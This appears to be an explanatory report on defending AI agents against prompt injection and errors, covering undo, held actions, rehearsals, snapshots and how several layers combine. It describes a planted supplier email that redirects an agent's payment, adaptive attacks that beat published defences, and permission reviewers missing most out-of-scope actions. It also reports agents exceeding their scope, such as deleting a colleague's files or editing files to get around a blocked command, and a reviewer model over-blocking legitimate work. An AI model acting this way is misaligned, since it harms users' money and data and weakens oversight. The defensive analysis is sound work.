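| Work on a copy, then a reviewed merge | The original | Until the merge | The reviewer |
| Rehearsal | Whatever the rehearsal can keep separate | Until someone applies the changes | Whoever approves them |

Drafts, holds, rehearsals and working on a copy delay an action's effect. Snapshots and soft deletion let the change happen but keep the data needed to undo it, so they protect against data loss but not disclosure.

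### Undo and damage confinement

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for building undo into the software that runs agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command. In their system, the Gorilla Execution Engine (GoEx), the agent acts first, and the user then reviews the outcome and keeps or reverses it.

GoEx pairs each action with one that undoes it, such as deleting a Slack message after posting it. A developer can supply these pairs in advance, or a language model can propose them. Since the model may be wrong, GoEx can first test a proposed pair on a small copy of a database or folder. The database's own transactions are more dependable. They keep changes provisional until the user commits them, but they are slower and may make other users wait.

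Patil and colleagues give sending an email as an example of an action that can't be undone. For such actions, GoEx relies on damage confinement, which means limiting what the agent can access. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent access only to that service. An agent asked to post on Slack therefore can't use the bank account, whatever text it reads, but an agent asked to pay invoices still can.

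Patil and colleagues presented a design and a list of open questions but no measured results. Few researchers have built rollback since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to undo effects on the outside world.

### Holding actions until the task is finished

An agent booking a holiday might reserve a flight, a hotel and a car, then email a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if the task fails, but holds the email until the whole task is ready to commit. The agent receives only a notice that the email is in a queue.

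Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a tool had failed or the information behind the email had changed.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Offsetting actions after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

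Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero but needed more custom code for each tool.

The last row matters because somebody has to classify every tool, and people disagree about reversibility. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 of the other 73 moved towards "harder to undo". A company unsure about a tool should therefore probably treat its actions as irreversible.

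Atomix responds to faults, and a successful prompt injection may not cause any. If the office assistant obeys the paper supplier's email and every tool works, the task completes and the payment goes out. Developers can add a check that runs just before the commit, but Atomix doesn't supply one.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent edits a shadow copy of its files while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Much like CaMeL, the system records which earlier results each change or message depends on, but it doesn't require a complete plan at the start. When the agent finishes, software checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

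This can expose a problem that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent investigating a breakdown reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a Slack message from the summary. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both routine, but Cordon can trace the message back to the key.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that ended in a forbidden effect. Without protection, all 45 effects occurred. Simplified versions of nine existing kinds of defence, each tried on five workflows, together stopped 14 effects in time and detected another five afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, but the same researchers designed both Cordon and the workflows, so this result is weak evidence about attacks that Cordon's rules don't anticipate. Tasks took 31 seconds on average instead of 26 when someone approved every risky action, although careful review would take longer than those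 five extra seconds.

### A one-day hold on the supplier's payment

Suppose the office assistant tries to pay the new account at ten on Monday morning. Software holds the payment until ten on Tuesday and meanwhile writes to the paper supplier at the address the company had on file before the email arrived. The message gives the amount and the new account number and asks whether they are correct. Ordinary code should send it from a fixed template, because the assistant may still be following the planted instruction.

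The supplier replies that the account isn't theirs, and an employee cancels the payment. This works even if the employee had believed the email and told the assistant to use the new details. The hold alone wouldn't have been enough, because the employee would learn nothing new by rereading the email. The confirmation goes to the supplier, who knows whether the account is theirs.

The company also has to decide what happens if a supplier doesn't reply. Suppose 70% of suppliers answer within a day. If the software releases the payment after a day without a reply, about 30% of these thefts succeed. If it holds the payment until the supplier replies, no theft succeeds for lack of a reply, but 30% of the suppliers who really have changed banks wait more than a day to be paid. For large sums, the longer wait is the better choice.

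The delay needn't affect many invoices. If three of the quarter's 300 invoices carry a new account number, the company can hold those three and pay the rest as usual. It can also start the hold when the invoice arrives, so an invoice due in 30 days won't be late unless the confirmation takes weeks.

This arrangement stops a thief who can write to the company in the supplier's name, but not one who has broken into the supplier's mailbox and can answer the confirmation request. A phone call is safer for large payments. The arrangement also fails if an earlier injection has changed the address on file, so the company should protect suppliers' contact details as strictly as their bank details.

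An approval can also go out of date during the hold. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes a new decision whenever any recorded fact behind the earlier one changes. In its example, a revision involving $7,200 stops a payment that the system had already allowed. For the paper supplier, a corrected invoice that arrives on Monday afternoon should cancel Monday morning's approval.

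### Rehearsals

Some commands have a dry-run mode, which lists what they would do without doing it. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe try, a tool that gives almost any Linux command a similar mode. It runs the command but redirects all file changes to a temporary directory, then lists the changes and lets the user choose whether to apply them.

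One example is a script that a language model wrote to clean up the folder containing it. If it is run from certain places, the script instead deletes everything the user has permission to delete. The command looks harmless to most people, but try's list of effects would include the user's entire home directory. Such a list addresses a weakness of many approval prompts, which show a command without its effects.

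Five scripts written by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under try as they did normally. Built-in dry runs are much faster, averaging 0.03 seconds compared with 0.26 for try, because they skip the work itself. But they can be incomplete. The dry run of the copying program rsync left out changes to its own log file, which try reported.

Rehearsing a command is safe only for effects that the rehearsal isolates from the real system. The tool try leaves network access on unless the user turns it off, so a rehearsed command could still send a file to a stranger. Lamprou and colleagues built try to catch accidents, not programs that deliberately evade it. An agent following planted instructions should therefore rehearse inside a sandbox with no network access.

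Rehearsing a payment requires the bank's help. Patil and colleagues suggest that service providers offer dry runs, so that users can preview an agent's action before it takes effect. A bank could, for example, show the name of the receiving account's holder, which might expose the thief.

### Snapshots and backups

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Someone or something saved the complete earlier state.
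- The person or agent doing the restoring can write it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup can meet the first condition but fail the third, as happens after a leak. *Parallax* (2026) therefore combines saving the state before destructive actions with human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy work. Suppose the assistant damages a shared document on Monday, a colleague adds a page on Tuesday, and on Wednesday someone restores the snapshot taken before the damage. This removes the new page along with the damage. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with test files. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the original, the assistant's version and the current one. The merge kept the colleague's work when the colleague and the assistant had edited separate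 paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out when their edits overlapped.

Working on a copy avoids much of this, because the agent's changes stay out of the original until the merge. It also makes undo more complete. In 15 trials, Cordon discarded a failed step in about four milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. An ordinary restore with the version control program Git left a median of 73 differences behind, because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and the task could not continue in any trial. But the safety of the merge depends on its review, and reviewers often miss defects in work that looks finished.

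Restoring the files after a prompt injection isn't enough if the planted text is still in the agent's context. AgentRewind, a system by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), returns both the context and the working folder to the same earlier point. With both models tested, agents using it completed more long engineering tasks than agents that carried on, started again or had a safety model review each action.

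In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back to an earlier point, and does so when it seems stuck. An agent that is successfully following a planted instruction, such as one to pay a thief, isn't stuck, so something outside the agent would have to trigger the return. AgentRewind also gives the agent notes from the abandoned attempt, and someone would need to check that these don't reintroduce the planted instruction.

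Returning an agent to an earlier state does not undo its network requests or calls to outside services. An agent returned to a point before a payment has no record of making it and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a remedy called ACRFence, which keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and checks it whenever an agent returns to an earlier state.

Backups also have to survive whatever the agent does, and PocketOS's ordinary backups didn't. An agent should be able to create snapshots but not delete them, and a different account should control how long they last. Some snapshots must also be old enough to predate the damage. If an agent followed planted text and entered false bank details in the supplier records three weeks ago, last night's snapshot contains them too.

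### Repair by the agent

When an action cannot be reversed exactly, someone has to work out a repair. Some systems plan repairs in advance. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes an offsetting action for each step before work starts and runs these in reverse order if something fails. Offsetting actions can also fail, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that they become harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's step may interfere with another's.

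Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied repairs that nobody had prepared in advance. They first collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written repair plans from people with programming skills. Participants tended to prefer quick repairs aimed at the immediate problem, even when another plan was more thorough or did more to prevent a repeat. Their priorities depended on the situation. In cases involving mental health support, for example, they cared more about communication and consulting the user. When two participants judged the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

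The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that each start after an agent has done some harm, such as exposing personal data or damaging files. The agent gets either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten possible plans for each task, and a second model chose one for the agent to carry out. This second model was either a general model given written criteria drawn from people's comments or a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons.

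People who compared the finished repairs preferred the trained chooser's to the plain agent's an estimated 67% of the time, and the figure was 61% for the chooser with written criteria. Choosing between plans helped most when the agent had only 15 steps. The percentages measure preference, not success, so many of the preferred repairs could still be incomplete. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that even the strongest agents it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, had limited ability to restore an earlier state. They did better with explicit guidance but still didn't recover fully. Newer models may do better.

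BackBench also assumes that someone has already noticed the harm, and noticing it may be the hardest part after a prompt injection. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. In the repair Li and colleagues show, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the mistake. But anyone who opened the spreadsheet before the agent deleted the message may have kept a copy.

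## How much protection do several layers give together?

Repairs start only after an attack has got past every layer, so the company needs to know how often that happens. Suppose three layers protect the office assistant. Tested separately, the input filter misses 20% of attacks, the reviewing model misses 5%, and the employee who approves payments misses 10%. If the failures are independent, an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next, and the company can multiply the rates:

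0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001

Only 0.1% of attacks get through, which is the usual argument for having several layers.

But perhaps every attack that gets past the reviewing model also gets past the filter and the employee. Then 5% of attacks get through, fifty times as many, and the filter and the employee add no protection. No more than 5% can get through, because the reviewing model stops the other 95% by itself.

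To find the combined miss rate, the company has to measure each layer on the attacks that the earlier layers let through. Suppose the filter misses 20% of attacks, the reviewing model misses 20% of those, and the employee misses half of the attacks that get past both. Then 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 2% of attacks succeed. The three layers could still have miss rates of 20%, 5% and 10% when each is tested alone on all attacks, so the company can't tell from separately published rates whether the combined rate is 0.1%, 2% or 5%.

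### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| How the three layers' failures relate | Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
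| Partly coinciding | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Coinciding as far as possible | 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

An attacker can send a thousand emails at very little cost. If all of them claimed to be from the paper supplier and went to one company, somebody would probably notice, but the attacker can spread them over many companies.

Attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan benchmark results for one, ten and a hundred attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for one and 200 attempts from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column below shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if the attempts were independent.

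| Model | Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | |
| | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some targets are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme case, suppose an attack works half the time against a tenth of targets and never against the rest. The first attempt then has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only about 10%. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the formula predicts, but it still raises the measured rate from 4.7% to 63%.

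An extra layer also helps less when an attacker can try many times. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts by about 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the formula predicts this pattern. Over 100 independent attempts, single-attempt rates of 7.03% and 2.09% would become 99.9% and 88%.

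### Information that every layer lacks

Layers tend to fail together when they all lack the same fact. The filter, the reviewing model and the employee may all read the paper supplier's email without being able to tell who owns the account it names. The clearest measurements of this problem come from coding agents that overstepped vague instructions, with no attacker involved.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

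Anthropic's 17% figure came from real incidents, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote borderline cases. They say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The 81% estimate applies to ambiguous requests, not to all of a developer's work.

Part of the 81% comes from edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. Such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. This may happen less in a real company, where changing a file in the project folder won't usually cancel a job on a server. But even among the 160 actions it examined, the reviewing model missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

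The reviewing model also seemed to respond to how dangerous an action looked. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single item and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. Its false-alarm rate was 9.2% in low-risk environments and 34.8% in high-risk ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in November by giving the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and the products' reviewing models approved between 54% and 93% of them. The agent had already made a mistake in each of these cases, so this is the kind of rate to use when multiplying the layers' failure rates.

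For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result contained the rule that the action broke. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The benchmark's rules let the agent delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewing model approved.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which items the agent could change, and had the reviewing models judge the same actions again.

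| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence lowered both error rates and also corrected the agents. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the rule stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Leaving that sentence out had therefore caused most of the failures in both layers.

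The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often aren't. A stated rule also doesn't help if the product fails to enforce it. Codex's reviewing model rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly because the harm looked limited or reversible.

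The reviewing models also needed facts that appear only in tool results, such as who owns a job. In a separate comparison across nine models, reviewers given the rule still missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations. Showing them the tool results as well cut this to 4%.

If the reviewing model sees the same material as the agent, the two are less likely to make the same accidental mistake but more likely to be manipulated by the same injected instructions.

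### Shared models and shared software

A second model from the same developer may miss the same attacks as the first. Qwen Code used the same model, Qwen 3.7 Max, as both agent and reviewer. Claude Code and Codex each used two different models from one developer.

Choosing a stronger reviewing model from that developer didn't help. When Yang and colleagues tried this with the original requests, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 in Qwen Code. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 in Claude Code, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to give a verdict whenever a case reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. Opus 5.5 also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a set of prompt injection tasks, compared with 23 for the usual model.

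Using a different developer's model isn't an obvious solution either. With the original requests, the nine models missed between 29% and 87% of unauthorised actions, so the choice of model matters. But even the setting that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones. Stating the rule reduced misses for every model. At least for vague requests, missing information seems to be a bigger problem than using two models from the same developer.

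A person doesn't necessarily add independent judgement. In Anthropic's experiment, adding human approvers to auto mode stopped only six more of 1,053 dangerous commands. A fixed rule that allows payments only to confirmed accounts is less likely to fail when a model does, because it depends on the company's records rather than on how convincing an email is.

Sometimes a layer adds no protection. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) gave coding agents malicious bug reports of the kind that anybody can file. Across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of the reports got past every defence. All the refusals came from the language models rather than the defences in the surrounding products, so someone who counted the layers in a product description would have overestimated the protection.

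The surrounding software can also weaken every model in the same way. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested the open-source agent OpenClaw with five models. Attacks through group chats succeeded in all 15 cases with all five, partly because OpenClaw presented other people's messages to the model as if the user had written them, a flaw that replacing the model would not have fixed.

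### Two layers around OpenClaw

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with working email, chat, web and file access and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small test balance. They tested it against 169 attacks with five goals, including stealing private data, switching off the machine's firewall and transferring money. Without extra defences, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

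The researchers then added two layers. An input filter scans text for known suspicious patterns before the model reads it. Before each tool call, fixed rules allow the call, block it or refer it to a person, depending on what the call would do, what the filter found and whether the session already includes untrusted material. They also wrote seven rules specific to the test environment, covering resources such as the wallet.

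With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls, sending eight to a person and blocking one. This combination takes little compute and is easy to understand, and neither layer needs a second language model.

But Zhao and colleagues count an attack as stopped when the rules send it to a person. If the reviewer approves the call, as people often do, the attack can still succeed. The researchers also wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested the defence with only one model. They warn against treating the result as evidence of general protection. The seven special rules did not cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, so a company with more to protect would probably see more interruptions.

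The zero is for both layers together, so it also doesn't show whether the filter stopped attacks that the rules would have missed. A third run with only the rules switched on would have helped answer that.

### Attackers who adapt

A miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is an average over that set. A real attacker can keep only the attacks that work, so the attacks a company eventually faces are more likely than the average test attack to get past every layer.

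In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere overcame twelve published defences in this way, most of them more than 90% of the time. They tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how often an attack would get through several layers combined. But a company can't safely estimate that by multiplying the near-zero attack success rates originally reported for most of those defences.

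Developers have since made their tests harder. Anthropic now reports attack success rates by number of attempts, with and without safeguards, and OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. Outside testers also keep some attacks secret from developers, so developers can't tune their defences to them.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in this way during a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then improved the reviewing model, mainly by giving it more information about its environment. Apollo retested the model on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

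On these unseen attacks, the improved version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic reasonably takes the gain on unseen attacks as evidence that it fixed more than the cases it was shown. The new misses are a reason to repeat old tests after every change to a layer.

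The 7% comes from attacks that Apollo designed to find weaknesses, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. It also describes only the reviewing model, not the whole product.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whole products. The firm tried 72 indirect injections ten times each against every combination of model and settings. In real use, a successful injection would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

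The test compared the agents with and without their automatic review. Claude Code's auto mode has a reviewing model and an input filter, which scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like an injection. Codex used Auto-review.

| Agent's model | Attack success without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
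| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

With the Claude models, nearly all the protection came from the model itself. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode had no effect and attempts were independent, a test of that size would still produce zero successes about 14% of the time. The result is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but very weak evidence about how much auto mode adds.

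Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they ran their three coding agents on 244 cases with planted instructions. None of the 732 runs produced an out-of-scope action for a reviewing model to catch, so the reviewing models could only raise false alarms. They blocked about 12% of legitimate actions in Claude Code, 0.7% in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code.

The effect of an extra layer is much clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%, so roughly 31% of the attacks that would have worked without it still got through. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 0.7% of actions caused by prompt injection. The tests differ too much to attribute the gap to one cause, but a company that multiplied rates from different tests could get a badly wrong estimate. Applying the 0.7% miss rate to the 19.03% attack success rate, for example, would have predicted a drop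 to about 0.1%.

#### Limits of the comparison

The testers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that isn't in the results, and didn't adapt them to the agents in the test. This could have made the test harder for the newer Claude models if related models share weaknesses, or easier if Anthropic had since corrected those weaknesses.

Both agents used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than complete products. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, where those safeguards might have helped. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

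#### What the zero can rule out

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios. Ten failures in one scenario mostly show that this particular attack is weak, and provide little evidence about a different one.

If each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 4%. If one attack in 25 worked every time, a random choice of 72 attacks would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The repetitions still help, because an attack that works on a quarter of tries would probably have succeeded at least once in ten tries.

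Both limits assume that the test scenarios are a random sample of future attacks. One untested attack could work reliably even if the test result is correct.

On 27 August, Willison (2026) relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. Neither the 80% nor the zero is an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general, because the first comes from one attack that a skilled person looked for and the second from 72 attacks prepared in advance.

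### Figures in system cards

Developers' system cards give attack success rates for the models themselves, which are usually the strongest layer. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, updated on 3 August, these rates vary widely with the kind of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the related model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The indirect rate, which for Sol is about 75 times the direct rate, is the relevant one for an office assistant that reads strangers' email.

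Trajectory Labs measured 19.03% for the same model without Auto-review, about five times OpenAI's indirect figure of 3.77%. Both could be right, since the attacks and tasks were different. Because results can vary this much between tests, Anthropic's figures for Opus 5, such as 2.0% after fifteen attempts, can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan benchmark reported by The Decoder. Attack success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were up to 92%. Those models date from late 2025, and resistance has improved so quickly that the figures are poor evidence about their successors.

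OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in its alignment section that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same applies to prompt injection, especially when a company's assistant uses different tools from those the developer tested.

The company can get a more useful figure by running one set of attacks against a copy of the whole assistant that can't move real money. It should record which layer stops each attack, then repeat the test with one layer switched off at a time. If switching off the input filter lets no more false invoices through, the filter adds no measurable protection against those attacks, whatever its published miss rate.
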